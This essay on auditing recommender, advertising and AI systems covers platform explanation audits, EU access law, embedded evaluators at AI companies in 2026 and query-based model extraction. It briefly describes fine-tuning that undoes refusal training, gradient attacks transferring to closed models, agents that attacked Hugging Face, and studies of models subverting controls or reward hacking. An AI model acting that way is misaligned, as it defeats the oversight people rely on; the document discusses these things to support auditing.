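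*When 'For You' Isn't for You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) starts from the concern that new TikTok users have less explicit control over their feeds. TikTok does not ask them whom they want to follow, but infers their interests from signals such as how long they watch a video. The researchers created new accounts and had each watch more than 200 videos on one topic, such as cooking, fitness or sports betting (Northeastern Global News, 2026).

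When the accounts then signalled disinterest, marking a video "Not Interested" was the most effective explicit signal, but TikTok had made the option hard to find. The unwanted topic came to dominate many accounts' feeds again once they stopped sending such signals. Kaplan and colleagues showed how the feed responds, and a user who wants to avoid betting videos can use that information without knowing how the algorithm weighs each signal.

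*TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) proposes a framework that classes each recommended video as an attempt to exploit a user's known interests or to explore new ones, and argues that this could generate fine-grained explanations for users. The framework relies on features that the researchers chose to capture how closely videos are related, and they say the list is not exhaustive. It can show that a video resembles others the user liked, but TikTok may have recommended the video for another reason.

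Audits that use sock puppet accounts leave much the same uncertainty. Le Merrer (2026) notes that YouTube's recommender takes in thousands of input features and that these audits use only a fraction of them.

### A code audit that measured the disclosure

Researchers who want to know why a system behaves as it does can read its code instead of testing its outputs. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) argue in *A Code-Level Audit of X* that output tests can establish how a platform behaves but not why. Transparency in this audit means disclosure, since X had published much of its recommender code in 2023 and again in 2025. At the time of the first release, X said that outsiders could "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users".

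The release runs to roughly 615,000 lines. Bekavac and Mayer began with the code that assembles a user's feed and traced each decision back to the components that produced it. They sorted every component into one of four classes, based on how much of it the release contained. At best, the release contained both the component's logic and its settings. For other components, it contained the logic without the settings, a visible request to a hidden service, or only a name.

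They found 13 dead ends, where code that runs depends on a model, service, list or setting that X did not publish. Several concern ranking. A post's base score is a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities that the viewer will like it, reply to it and so on:

$$\text{score}=\sum_k w_k\,p_k.$$

A model that X did not release produces the probabilities $p_k$. The published code sets all 30 ranking weights to zero by default, which would give every post a score of zero. X sets the real values elsewhere. This is nearly the case imagined in the previous section, in which a platform publishes its ranking code but withholds the weights.

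Bekavac and Mayer give the example of a reply by an author with a paid blue checkmark, scored for someone who does not follow that author. X's code multiplies the reply's score by 0.75 because the author is outside the viewer's network, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves 56.25% of the base score. X may override both numbers, so a reader can learn which adjustments the code makes but cannot be sure of their size.

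The code also passes the author's checkmark to the hidden ranking model, so a reader cannot tell whether the checkmark raises or lowers the score. The 2023 code explicitly multiplied the scores of authors with the checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else, but those boosts no longer run.

X's language model, Grok, adds to the difficulty. Grok can label posts if X switches the feature on, and filters remove those labelled as spam. Outsiders can see the filters but not how Grok assigns the label. The code also has a label for a post's political leaning. A comment in the code says that this label does not affect recommendations, and nothing in the release contradicts it. The code can also log how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts each user received. This logging is off by default, but outsiders do not know whether X has turned it on.

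Old code can also mislead auditors. Bekavac and Mayer counted 36 references to undefined settings in parts of X's release that the current feed never uses. If they hadn't checked which code runs, they would have mistaken these for further dead ends and reported on mechanisms that X had abandoned.

They asked how far a code release lets outsiders audit a working recommender. For X, they recorded what the release leaves out and produced a list of materials for an auditor to request. To test the effect of the checkmark, they suggest requesting scores for matched posts that differ only in the author's verification status. This is a paired output test, like the two loan applications, so even an auditor with the code may need to compare outputs.

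*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes a case in which disclosure worked better. In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the platform's automatic image cropping often favoured white faces over Black faces. Twitter released the algorithm and held a contest inviting outsiders to find its biases. Outside researchers and Twitter's own team confirmed the racial bias, and the company stopped using the algorithm for most image previews. Outsiders could test the cropping algorithm Twitter released, whereas X's release lacks the model that does the ranking.

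*Can AI be Auditable?* also describes a Dutch agency that used a rule-based risk profile to help check student grants from 2012 to 2023. Using data the agency provided, auditors found that the profile had a discriminatory impact. They needed data on whom the rules affected, even though the rules were simple.

On the blog mathbabe (2024), the auditor Cathy O'Neil calls explanations of algorithms "almost always nonsense" and urges auditors to test instead whether an algorithm causes meaningful harm. O'Neil leaves repairs to engineers because an auditor who is also paid to fix problems has an incentive to find fixable ones.

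This advice fits most of the audits above, which detected harm by comparing outputs. It helps less when several parties could be responsible, as with the gender gap in Google's job ads. Datta and colleagues left it to the companies, or to regulators who could see inside the system, to determine who had caused the gap.

### Audits of the reasons that platforms give users

In some audits, researchers study the transparency tool itself by comparing a list or explanation that a platform offers its users with facts the researchers control. The promise and the measurement match in these audits because both concern what the platform tells people.

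Datta and colleagues examined Ad Settings, a page on which Google showed users what it had inferred about their interests and demographics. Google presented the page as a way to increase transparency and control, which makes it a case of disclosure. The researchers first had to decide what would count as a failure. They could not expect Google to reveal everything, and it might list one interest while serving ads based on a related one. They therefore tested only for an extreme case, which they called opacity, where some browsing changes the ads but leaves the settings page unchanged. If $A$ stands for the ads and $S$ for the settings page, they looked for

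$$A(\text{visits})\neq A(\text{no visits})\quad\text{while}\quad S(\text{visits})=S(\text{no visits}).$$

The researchers built a tool called AdFisher, which ran the experiment with automated browsers. One randomly assigned group visited websites about substance abuse while the other waited, and then both collected ads from a news site. The researchers trained a classifier on part of the data to tell the groups apart, so they didn't have to guess which ads would differ, and tested it on the rest. It succeeded because only the browsers that had visited the substance-abuse sites received ads for a clinic called Watershed Rehab. The two groups' Ad Settings pages did not differ.

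Random assignment allowed Datta and colleagues to conclude that the visits had caused the change in ads, and therefore that the page omitted something that affected the ads. Such an experiment can prove that a list omits something, but no number of experiments can prove that it is complete, because an untested kind of browsing might still have an effect.

The page did give users some control. In another experiment, both groups visited a dating site, and one then removed dating from its listed interests. Dating ads remained among the top ads only for the group that had kept the interest. A user who saw this might well trust the page but would still not learn that visits to substance-abuse sites affected the ads.

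AdFisher also produces explanations, which are the ads that best distinguish the two groups. From these the researcher can see which outputs changed but not why Google changed them, although the word "explanation" could suggest either.

Andreou and colleagues used a more direct method to check the reasons Facebook gives for showing ads. They were motivated by a general concern that systems which make decisions about people are often black boxes and need to be more transparent. They studied two tools: a "Why am I seeing this?" button, which gives the reasons for one ad, and a page of attributes that Facebook had inferred about a user.

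The researchers ran their own ad campaigns, so they could compare the audience they had requested with Facebook's explanation. They found that the explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. Quartz reports, for example, that Facebook falsely gave a location as a reason when the researchers had not specified one.

An advertiser could also exploit explanations that reveal only some of its criteria by combining a sensitive criterion with a harmless one, in the hope that users would see only the harmless one. Facebook told Quartz that it aimed to catch malicious advertisers during its review, before their ads ran. An auditor who relied on the explanations would therefore also be relying on that review.

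TikTok introduced a similar feature for videos, saying it wanted "to help people understand why a particular video has been recommended" (quoted in Pixel Envy's *TikTok to Begin Showing Users Why a Video Was Recommended to Them*). Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) asked in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* whether these explanations provided the transparency that users wanted and regulators had begun to require. They collected videos and explanations with sock puppet accounts, then compared the explanations with the videos' metadata and with everything the accounts had done.

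TikTok told an account that had never posted a comment "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended. Mousavi and colleagues controlled the account, so they knew the statement was false without needing a statistical test. The figure comes from a single account and is not an error rate for TikTok as a whole, but they found that many explanations were incompatible with what their accounts had done. They also found generic reasons in every explanation, such as a video's popularity in the user's country, which could be true without explaining how TikTok had personalised the feed.

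Mousavi and colleagues could reject the stated reason but could not identify the true one. TikTok might have chosen those videos well and attached the wrong text, or the system might have used a signal that none of its standard phrases describes.

TikTok's general documentation has similar gaps. *TikTok Search Recommendations* (2025) examines the search terms that TikTok suggests alongside videos. On its pages for creators, the company attributes these suggestions to AI and a "variety of factors" and names two, the comments on a video and what other people search for after watching it. Readers cannot tell whether TikTok also uses transcripts of the audio. TikTok also states that users can report the suggestions. The researchers checked this and found that users could report those at the top of the comments but not those below the video.

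Advertising platforms have since changed how they choose audiences, which makes their explanations harder to judge. In *Why am I Still Seeing This*, Castleman and Korolova (2024) returned to the button that Andreou and colleagues had studied on Facebook, whose owner is now called Meta. They examined whether the reasons it gives help people control their ads, and also tested "See less", a setting meant to reduce ads on a chosen topic. They recruited 201 participants, assigned each to one of two ad topics, parenting or body weight control, and collected 3,868 ads over three rounds about a week apart. They asked a randomly chosen half of each group to mark its topic "See less", and 46 of the 110 parenting participants and 28 of the 91 body weight control participants did so. The table gives the average share of ads related to the topic, with partly related ads counted as half.

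| Topic | Group | First round | Last round | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parenting | No change to settings | 13.0% | 19.1% | +6.1 |
| Parenting | Marked "See less" | 16.3% | 13.9% | −2.4 |
| Body weight control | No change to settings | 2.9% | 16.1% | +13.2 |
| Body weight control | Marked "See less" | 3.8% | 11.4% | +7.6 |

The increases are unsurprising, because the researchers had asked participants who saw no related ads to visit relevant advertisers' websites. For both topics, people who marked "See less" fared somewhat better than those who did not, but neither difference was statistically significant. Castleman and Korolova call the control ineffective. But with so few participants and at most 22 ads from each, their data cannot rule out a modest benefit.

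Their results on explanations are clearer. They classed an explanation as generic if it cited only age, gender, language or a location as broad as the United States. For local ads, such as those for a service available in only one town, 67% of explanations were generic, 17% cited an interest and 16% cited the user's activity. A person who learns that an advertiser wanted to reach adults in the United States still does not know why an ad for a nearby business appeared, or which setting might stop it.

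Such a reason may still be true. Meta's Advantage+ tool can select an audience from people's past behaviour without the advertiser naming any interests. Suppose a nursery school specifies only adults in the United States and leaves the rest of the selection to this tool. The explanation accurately repeats the school's choice but omits Meta's decision to show the ad to a parent who lives nearby. Ali and colleagues had already shown from outside Meta that such delivery decisions affect who sees an ad.

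Castleman and Korolova could not see which advertisers used Advantage+, so they present it as a likely cause. In the last round, most of the 222 ads related to participants' assigned topics also came with generic reasons, so people who had asked to see fewer ads on a topic could not tell from the reasons why they were still getting those ads.

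## What law and access agreements let an auditor see

Bekavac and Mayer ended their study of X's code with a list of materials for an auditor to request. X can refuse these requests unless a law or a contract obliges it to comply. European law can require a company to explain a decision to the person it concerns, and to open its system to an examiner, such as a regulator, an appointed auditor or a researcher. A borrower who is refused a loan needs to understand one decision, while an examiner needs access to many decisions, the model or the company's records.

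### Explanations owed to the person affected

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A company may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the result. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the expected consequences. Only a recital, part of the non-binding preamble, mentions an explanation of the individual decision, and lawyers long disagreed about whether people had a right to one.

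The EU Court of Justice settled much of this dispute on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because the customer could not be expected to understand them. The Court suggested that a company might instead say how much a change in the data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. Some researchers, however, argue that post-hoc explanations cannot meet the law's aims.

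The Court also ruled that a company invoking trade secrets must hand the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person who complained may see. The authority may therefore learn more about the system than that person does.

The invented lender's letter, "an income of 50 would have been enough", follows the Court's suggestion but leaves out the district flag, so it hardly describes the principles the lender applied. The applicant could find the flag by requesting a copy of their personal data, which Article 15 also entitles them to. Neither right extends to auditors, but applicants can share what they receive.

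The EU's AI Act extends the right to an explanation to some decisions that a human helps to make. Article 86 applies when an organisation relies on the output of a high-risk system, such as one that assesses creditworthiness or ranks job applicants, and the decision significantly affects someone who believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision, which is transparency in the sense of giving reasons. Article 13 mainly concerns disclosure to the organisation using the system, such as a bank or employer. The provider must make a high-risk system transparent enough for that organisation to interpret the output, and must supply instructions covering the system's accuracy, limits and known risks.

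Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026, postponed the Article 13 duty to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The package did not change the date for Article 86. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether a refused applicant can rely on it in December 2026.

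### Duties to open a platform to examiners

The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, these companies must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company meets its obligations under the Act, such as assessing the risks its service poses to society and stating the main parameters of its recommender system. The company must answer the auditor's questions and provide access to all relevant data and premises. The auditor issues an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative.

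Most of the first companies covered by the Digital Services Act published their audit reports in November 2024. Auditors under Article 37 can see records that sock puppet studies cannot reach, which helps with traceability. The public sees the auditor's opinion and any evidence the company does not remove as confidential. The auditor works under contract to the company and assesses it against the Act's obligations. A harm that breaches none of those obligations may fall outside the audit.

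Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives data access to people the platform has not hired. Regulators can demand the data they need to check compliance, and can require a platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. Since 29 October 2025, when the European Commission's detailed rules took effect, researchers have been able to apply through a national regulator for data that is not public. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, show that they can protect the data, and study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. The platform has 15 days to object that it lacks the data, or that access would create significant vulnerabilities in its security or in the protection of confidential information such as trade secrets. An objection must include an alternative.

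A separate part of Article 40 entitles researchers to data that is already public on a platform, and the Commission's main enforcement on researchers' access has concerned this part. In October 2025 it took the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made such data too hard to get. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access and partly over its checkmarks and advertising archive. Any user can view this public data one post at a time, but researchers need it in bulk to expose a platform's behaviour. It does not contain the ranking weights. The Commission itself has asked for more than public data, telling X in January 2025 to hand over internal documents about its recommender and recent changes to it.

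### What more access makes possible

An examiner with a right to data still has to know what to ask for. Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits of AI systems need more than black-box access, which lets an auditor only submit inputs and see the outputs. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter, and good outputs on those inputs do not prove that the model has no faults. The auditor also cannot test the parts of a system separately, so a filter that blocks harmful answers can hide a dangerous model until somebody gets past the filter. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without correcting the underlying fault.

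With white-box access, the auditor can compute gradients, which measure how a small change to an input or an internal value would change the output. An auditor looking for an input that makes the model fail can follow the gradient instead of guessing. The resulting attacks can look like gibberish, so a person typing plausible questions would be unlikely to find them. Casper and colleagues point out that some of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as white-box attacks on open models.

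The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo that training. Fine-tuning therefore reveals abilities that a model still has but does not normally show, and that someone with a leaked copy could recover.

To show what interpretability might add, Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who suspects that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With queries alone, the auditor's only evidence against this would be conversations in which the chatbot did not pander. With access to the model's internal activity, the auditor can train a classifier on that activity to tell whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no classifier could tell, the model could not be pandering, because it would not be representing the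 user's politics. In practice, one classifier's failure is weaker evidence, because a better one might succeed. A successful classifier would not prove pandering either, because a model can represent a user's politics without its answers depending on them.

Auditors can learn things from documents and data that they cannot learn from the model. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and sexual material, including child abuse content, that others had overlooked. Training records can show where the developer took shortcuts, such as collecting human feedback from an unrepresentative group. With the developer's own test results, the auditor can concentrate on what the developer did not test. Access to documents and data supports traceability, while auditors use white-box access to try to follow how the model produces its outputs.

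Casper and colleagues infer the value of access from the techniques it permits, and did not measure whether auditors who have it find more faults. Cen and Alur defend black-box access because queries show how the system behaves in practice, work for any kind of model and carry fewer risks than stronger access. But they don't settle when an auditor needs more access, so the two papers disagree less than the title of Casper and colleagues' paper suggests. An auditor needs queries to find out whether the lender's flag changes decisions, but has a good reason to ask for the weights when seeking assurance that a language model has no hidden dangerous ability.

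### Objections to access and proposed remedies

Companies object that auditors could leak trade secrets or the model itself. A leaked model also endangers the public if criminals can use it. Casper and colleagues report that Google, while lobbying on the AI Act in 2021, told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify a system than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. They call this claim unsubstantiated. They suspect that companies also refuse access because an audit may expose poor performance or careless risk management and lead to legal liability.

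To protect the parameters, a developer can keep the model on its own computers and let the auditor run white-box tests remotely. The auditor might develop a test on a mock model and mock data, then submit it to run on the real ones. This is hard to secure because a clever auditor could use some internal values to reconstruct the parameters. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure for ruling on disputed requests. The developer can also bring auditors to its offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Financial auditing offers legal protections, including confidentiality clauses and rules against conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues expect that, with these precautions, auditors would pose a risk comparable to that of employees, whom rival developers regularly try to recruit.

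Privacy is a harder objection when the records contain users' conversations or applicants' finances, because those people have not agreed to let an auditor read them. The EU's rules on researchers' access allow for secure environments where researchers can analyse data without taking it away. Evaluators also need to keep their questions private, because a developer that sees them can train its model on them, and the next test will then measure that preparation. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) examines the needs of both sides and considers cryptographic and hardware-based solutions.

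### Evaluators inside AI companies in late 2026

No European duty described above gives outside researchers a right to a frontier language model's parameters. Evaluators get access by agreement with the companies, and these agreements changed considerably within a year. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it reviewed and approved outside assessors' publications, and its sample contract treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models. This included the raw chain of thought, which is the text a model produces while working towards an answer.

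After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, evaluators pressed for more access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company uses a model internally, and they depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. Apollo Research concluded that evaluators needed the same access as employees.

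Anthropic announced in October that it had begun to give METR "employee-like access". Six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see the evidence and report their conclusions. Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

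OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors. The table sets out the main terms.

| Arrangement | What evaluators may see | What they may publish | What the company may withhold | Main meaning of transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, documents and data | Conclusions about risk | Any non-public information | Traceability |
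| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, versions saved during training, training data and records, monitoring systems | Two reports, with methods and limits | Confidential information, including evidence | Traceability and exposed behaviour |
| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its assessment | Confidential information | Exposed behaviour and traceability |
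| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected internal tests, transcripts, safety documents | A report on released models only | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Exposed behaviour |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal activity of models | Findings as the work progresses | Confidential information | A model that people can follow, chiefly for OpenAI's staff |

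METR's first report from Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much a right to redact can matter. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that using AI for research accounted for most of the speed-up. It disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to state its main conclusions and say where redactions affected them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

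The British parliament's business committee asked Anthropic about the missing material. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused to supply it, saying the material could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and members of parliament cannot check METR's verdict without it.

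METR did use its freedom to disagree in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold by then. METR had read a private version of Anthropic's risk report and extensive non-public data.

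The evaluators at OpenAI have narrower tasks. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a four-month project in which six people from Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which let OpenAI ask for the removal of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators establish it independently. The evaluators may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits their conclusions.

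Critics doubt that this amounts to the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with staff the company has not pre-approved. Employees can point out what evaluators have overlooked, so these limits may matter more than the number of models OpenAI offers. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

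Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not like an employee's. The non-profit research lab will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a good score without doing the task properly). Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves its staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though Apollo Research expects some of the most severe risks to come from such models. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

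Goodfire's work comes closest to interpretability in the strict sense, because its researchers will analyse the internal activity of OpenAI's models. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may make the models safer, but outsiders can judge that only from what Goodfire publishes.

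## Whether an explanation tells an auditor more than the outputs do

The first of the four premises is that a company's post-hoc explanations, sent with every output, give an auditor information that would be harder to get from the outputs alone. An auditor with unlimited queries could usually compute LIME or SHAP explanations without the company, so receiving them from the company mainly reduces the number of queries the auditor needs.

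An explanation can also contain information about data the auditor has never seen. In the loan example, the district flag's SHAP credit of −7 is its weight of −10 multiplied by 0.7, the share of the lender's applicants who come from unflagged districts. An auditor who knows the weight can work out that the other 30% come from flagged districts, and no query to the model would return that figure.

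### An audit as a series of queries

In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) calculated how many queries different kinds of explanation can save. The auditor wants to know whether a model is sensitive to one particular feature, such as a home postcode that may be a proxy for race. The company keeps the model secret but answers queries. When the auditor sends an input, the company returns the model's decision with an explanation of a kind that both sides agreed on beforehand. The auditor then either sends another input or stops and answers yes or no.

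A *pair* is two inputs that differ only in that feature, and a pair is *responsive* if the model's decisions on the two inputs differ. The loan applications with the flag at 1 and at 0 formed a responsive pair. A *score function* gives each model a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly it has the property under audit. For sensitivity, the score of a model $h$ is

$$s(h)=\Pr(\text{a randomly drawn pair is responsive}).$$

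A property is *testable* if any two models that make the same decision on every input also have the same score for that property. Sensitivity is testable because it depends only on decisions, but the lender's motive for adding the flag is not, because two lenders could use identical rules for different reasons.

An *(ε, δ)-auditor* answers yes with probability at least $1-\delta$ when the score is above $\epsilon$, and always answers no when the score is zero. If the score is above zero but no higher than $\epsilon$, the auditor may give either answer.

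An auditor can meet this standard without explanations by drawing pairs at random and answering yes as soon as one is responsive. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of all pairs is responsive, the chance that $n$ random pairs include none is $(1-\epsilon)^n$. To keep this chance at or below $\delta$, the auditor needs

$$n\geq\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\epsilon)},$$

which is on the order of $(1/\epsilon)\log(1/\delta)$. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, that is 299 pairs, or 598 loan applications. Random testing works for any model and never raises a false alarm, because a responsive pair is itself the proof. But an auditor who finds none in 299 has shown only that responsive pairs are probably rare.

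Yadav and colleagues compared this baseline with auditors who know what kind of model the company uses and can use its structure. In the table, $d$ is the number of inputs and $C$ is a constant that depends on $d$.

| Kind of model | What the company returns | Queries needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Decisions | On the order of $(1/\epsilon)\log(1/\delta)$ random pairs |
| Linear | Decisions | On the order of $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ |
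| Linear | Decisions and nearest counterfactuals | 1 |
| Linear | Decisions and anchors | On the order of $d\log(2C/\epsilon)$ |
| Decision tree | Decisions and decision paths | On the order of the number of nodes |

### One query on the loan rule

A linear model adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, as the loan rule does. The boundary between its approvals and refusals is flat, and the shortest route to a flat surface meets it at a right angle. The model's weights point in exactly that direction. For an input $x$, weights $w$ and a constant $b$, the nearest point $x''$ on the boundary satisfies

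$$x-x''=\frac{w\cdot x+b}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

The nearest counterfactual lies just past $x''$. It therefore changes each input in proportion to that input's weight, and leaves an input unchanged only if its weight is zero. The auditor only needs to check the entry for the feature in question.

The refused applicant's score of 15 falls 5 short of the threshold, and the rule's weights are 1, −1 and −10. The squares of the weights add up to 102, and 5 divided by 102 is about 0.049, so the nearest change is

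$$0.049\times(1,\,-1,\,-10)\approx(+0.05,\,-0.05,\,-0.49).$$

Income rises slightly, debt falls slightly, and the flag drops from 1 to 0.51, which brings the score to 20. Because the last entry is not zero, the auditor can answer yes. The auditor could not have learned anything about the flag from the refusal alone.

The auditor could then write down the whole rule. The three changes give the ratios between the weights, and the point where they end gives the threshold. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that use explanations to extract private information, describes a similar result, in which exact counterfactuals let an attacker recover a linear classifier completely from a few well-chosen queries.

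The auditor needs 598 queries instead of one only when testing at random, and an auditor who knows that the rule is linear has no reason to do that. This auditor could send applications with no debt and no flag, halving the income each time. The lender approves incomes of 100, 50 and 25 and refuses 12.5. The auditor then resubmits the income of 25 with the flag at 1, and the lender refuses it, for a total of five queries. If the deduction for the district were 1 instead of 10, the auditor would need eight queries, because the income would have to be closer to the threshold before changing the flag altered the decision.

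The counterfactual is more valuable when the feature has no effect, because a zero in the last entry of an exact counterfactual rules out a deduction of any size. An auditor who only tests outputs, however close to the threshold, can't rule out a deduction too small for those tests to detect.

### What the one-query result assumes

The auditor has to know that the model is linear. Suppose the lender applies the district deduction only to applicants with debts above 30. An applicant from a flagged district with an income of 20 and a debt of 10 is refused, and the nearest change that would get the loan approved is to an income of 25 and a debt of 5. That change leaves the district flag as it is, so an auditor who believed the model was linear would clear the lender, even though the lender still refuses other applicants because of the flag.

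The counterfactual also has to be the exact nearest point in a space where every input can take any value. But a district's flag can only be 0 or 1, not a value such as 0.51, so changing it means moving a distance of 1. An applicant from a flagged district with an income of 49 and a debt of 20 is short by only 1. Half a unit more income and half a unit less debt would make up the difference, at a distance of 0.71. The nearest counterfactual is then exact and true, but it doesn't mention the district.

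The explanation also depends on the unit of money. If money is measured in tens of thousands, the first applicant's shortfall of 5 becomes 0.5, and the nearest valid change is 0.25 more income and 0.25 less debt. That change has a distance of 0.35, so the flag disappears from this explanation too. Neither the change of unit nor the restriction to real districts alters any of the lender's decisions.

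Finally, the company has to answer truthfully, which is hard to verify. Bhattacharjee (2024) proved in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* that even basic consistency checks on explanations can require a very large number of queries.

### Anchors and decision paths

An anchor is a region around an input, usually a box such as "income below 45 and debt above 20", in which the model makes the same decision for all or nearly all inputs. Some anchors give an auditor no information beyond the decision itself. Suppose an auditor knows that a higher income never hurts an applicant, and sees the lender refuse someone who earns 45. The auditor can already infer that the lender would refuse the same applicant with a lower income, so an anchor that covers only those cases adds nothing. For linear models, Yadav and colleagues constructed such anchors for every query, and the auditor then needed about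 as many queries as one who received only decisions.

Typical anchors did better in the experiments. On a data set about adults' incomes, an auditor who used them estimated the model's weights with lower error and fewer than half as many queries. Each anchor gave the auditor the model's decisions on up to 30 further points. The anchors therefore helped by supplying more outputs, rather than a different kind of information.

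A decision tree applies a series of tests to the inputs, so the natural explanation of a decision is the path from the top of the tree to that decision. The auditor looks for the feature on this path. If it is not there, the auditor picks a test on the path at random and changes the input to get a different result, which leads down another branch. In the worst case, the auditor has to explore the whole tree.

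On average, the search was much shorter. Yadav and colleagues trained trees on three public data sets and ran each audit 1,000 times. The table gives the average number of queries for the shallowest and deepest trees they tested.

| Data and feature | Depth | Nodes | Queries with paths | Queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income, gender | 9 | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Adult income, gender | 15 | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
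| Forest cover, wilderness area | 7 | 119 | 2 | 17 |
| Forest cover, wilderness area | 15 | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default, sex | 9 | 234 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit default, sex | 15 | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

The comparison favours the paths because an auditor using them answers yes on finding the feature in the tree, while an auditor using random testing waits for a decision to change. A tree can branch on an applicant's sex and reach the same decision on both branches, so that the feature is in the path but no two applicants who differ only in sex get different decisions. The path still gives the auditor a good idea of where to look, and a single well-chosen pair of applicants would confirm whether the feature matters.

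### Gradients and the cost of revealing too much

Some explanations contain even more information than counterfactuals do. The gradient of the loan rule's score, its rate of change with each input, is (1, −1, −10), which is the complete list of weights. An auditor who receives scores could get the same list from four ordinary queries, one for the original application and one with each input changed in turn. The gradient saves few queries when there are three inputs, but an image classifier may have hundreds or thousands of inputs.

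*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) proves that a person can recover a network that behaves identically to one with a single hidden layer from on the order of $h\log h$ gradients and outputs, where $h$ is the number of hidden units. With outputs alone, the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to $dh$, where $d$ is the number of input features. The method looks for jumps in the gradient, which occur where a hidden unit switches on or off. The size and direction of each jump give that unit's weights up to sign, and further queries determine the sign.

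Milli and colleagues also copied networks that classify handwritten digits. According to *SoK*, a copy with 95% accuracy took ten queries that returned gradients, or 1,000 that returned only labels. For two larger image networks, reaching a lower accuracy took roughly a tenth as many queries with gradients as without.
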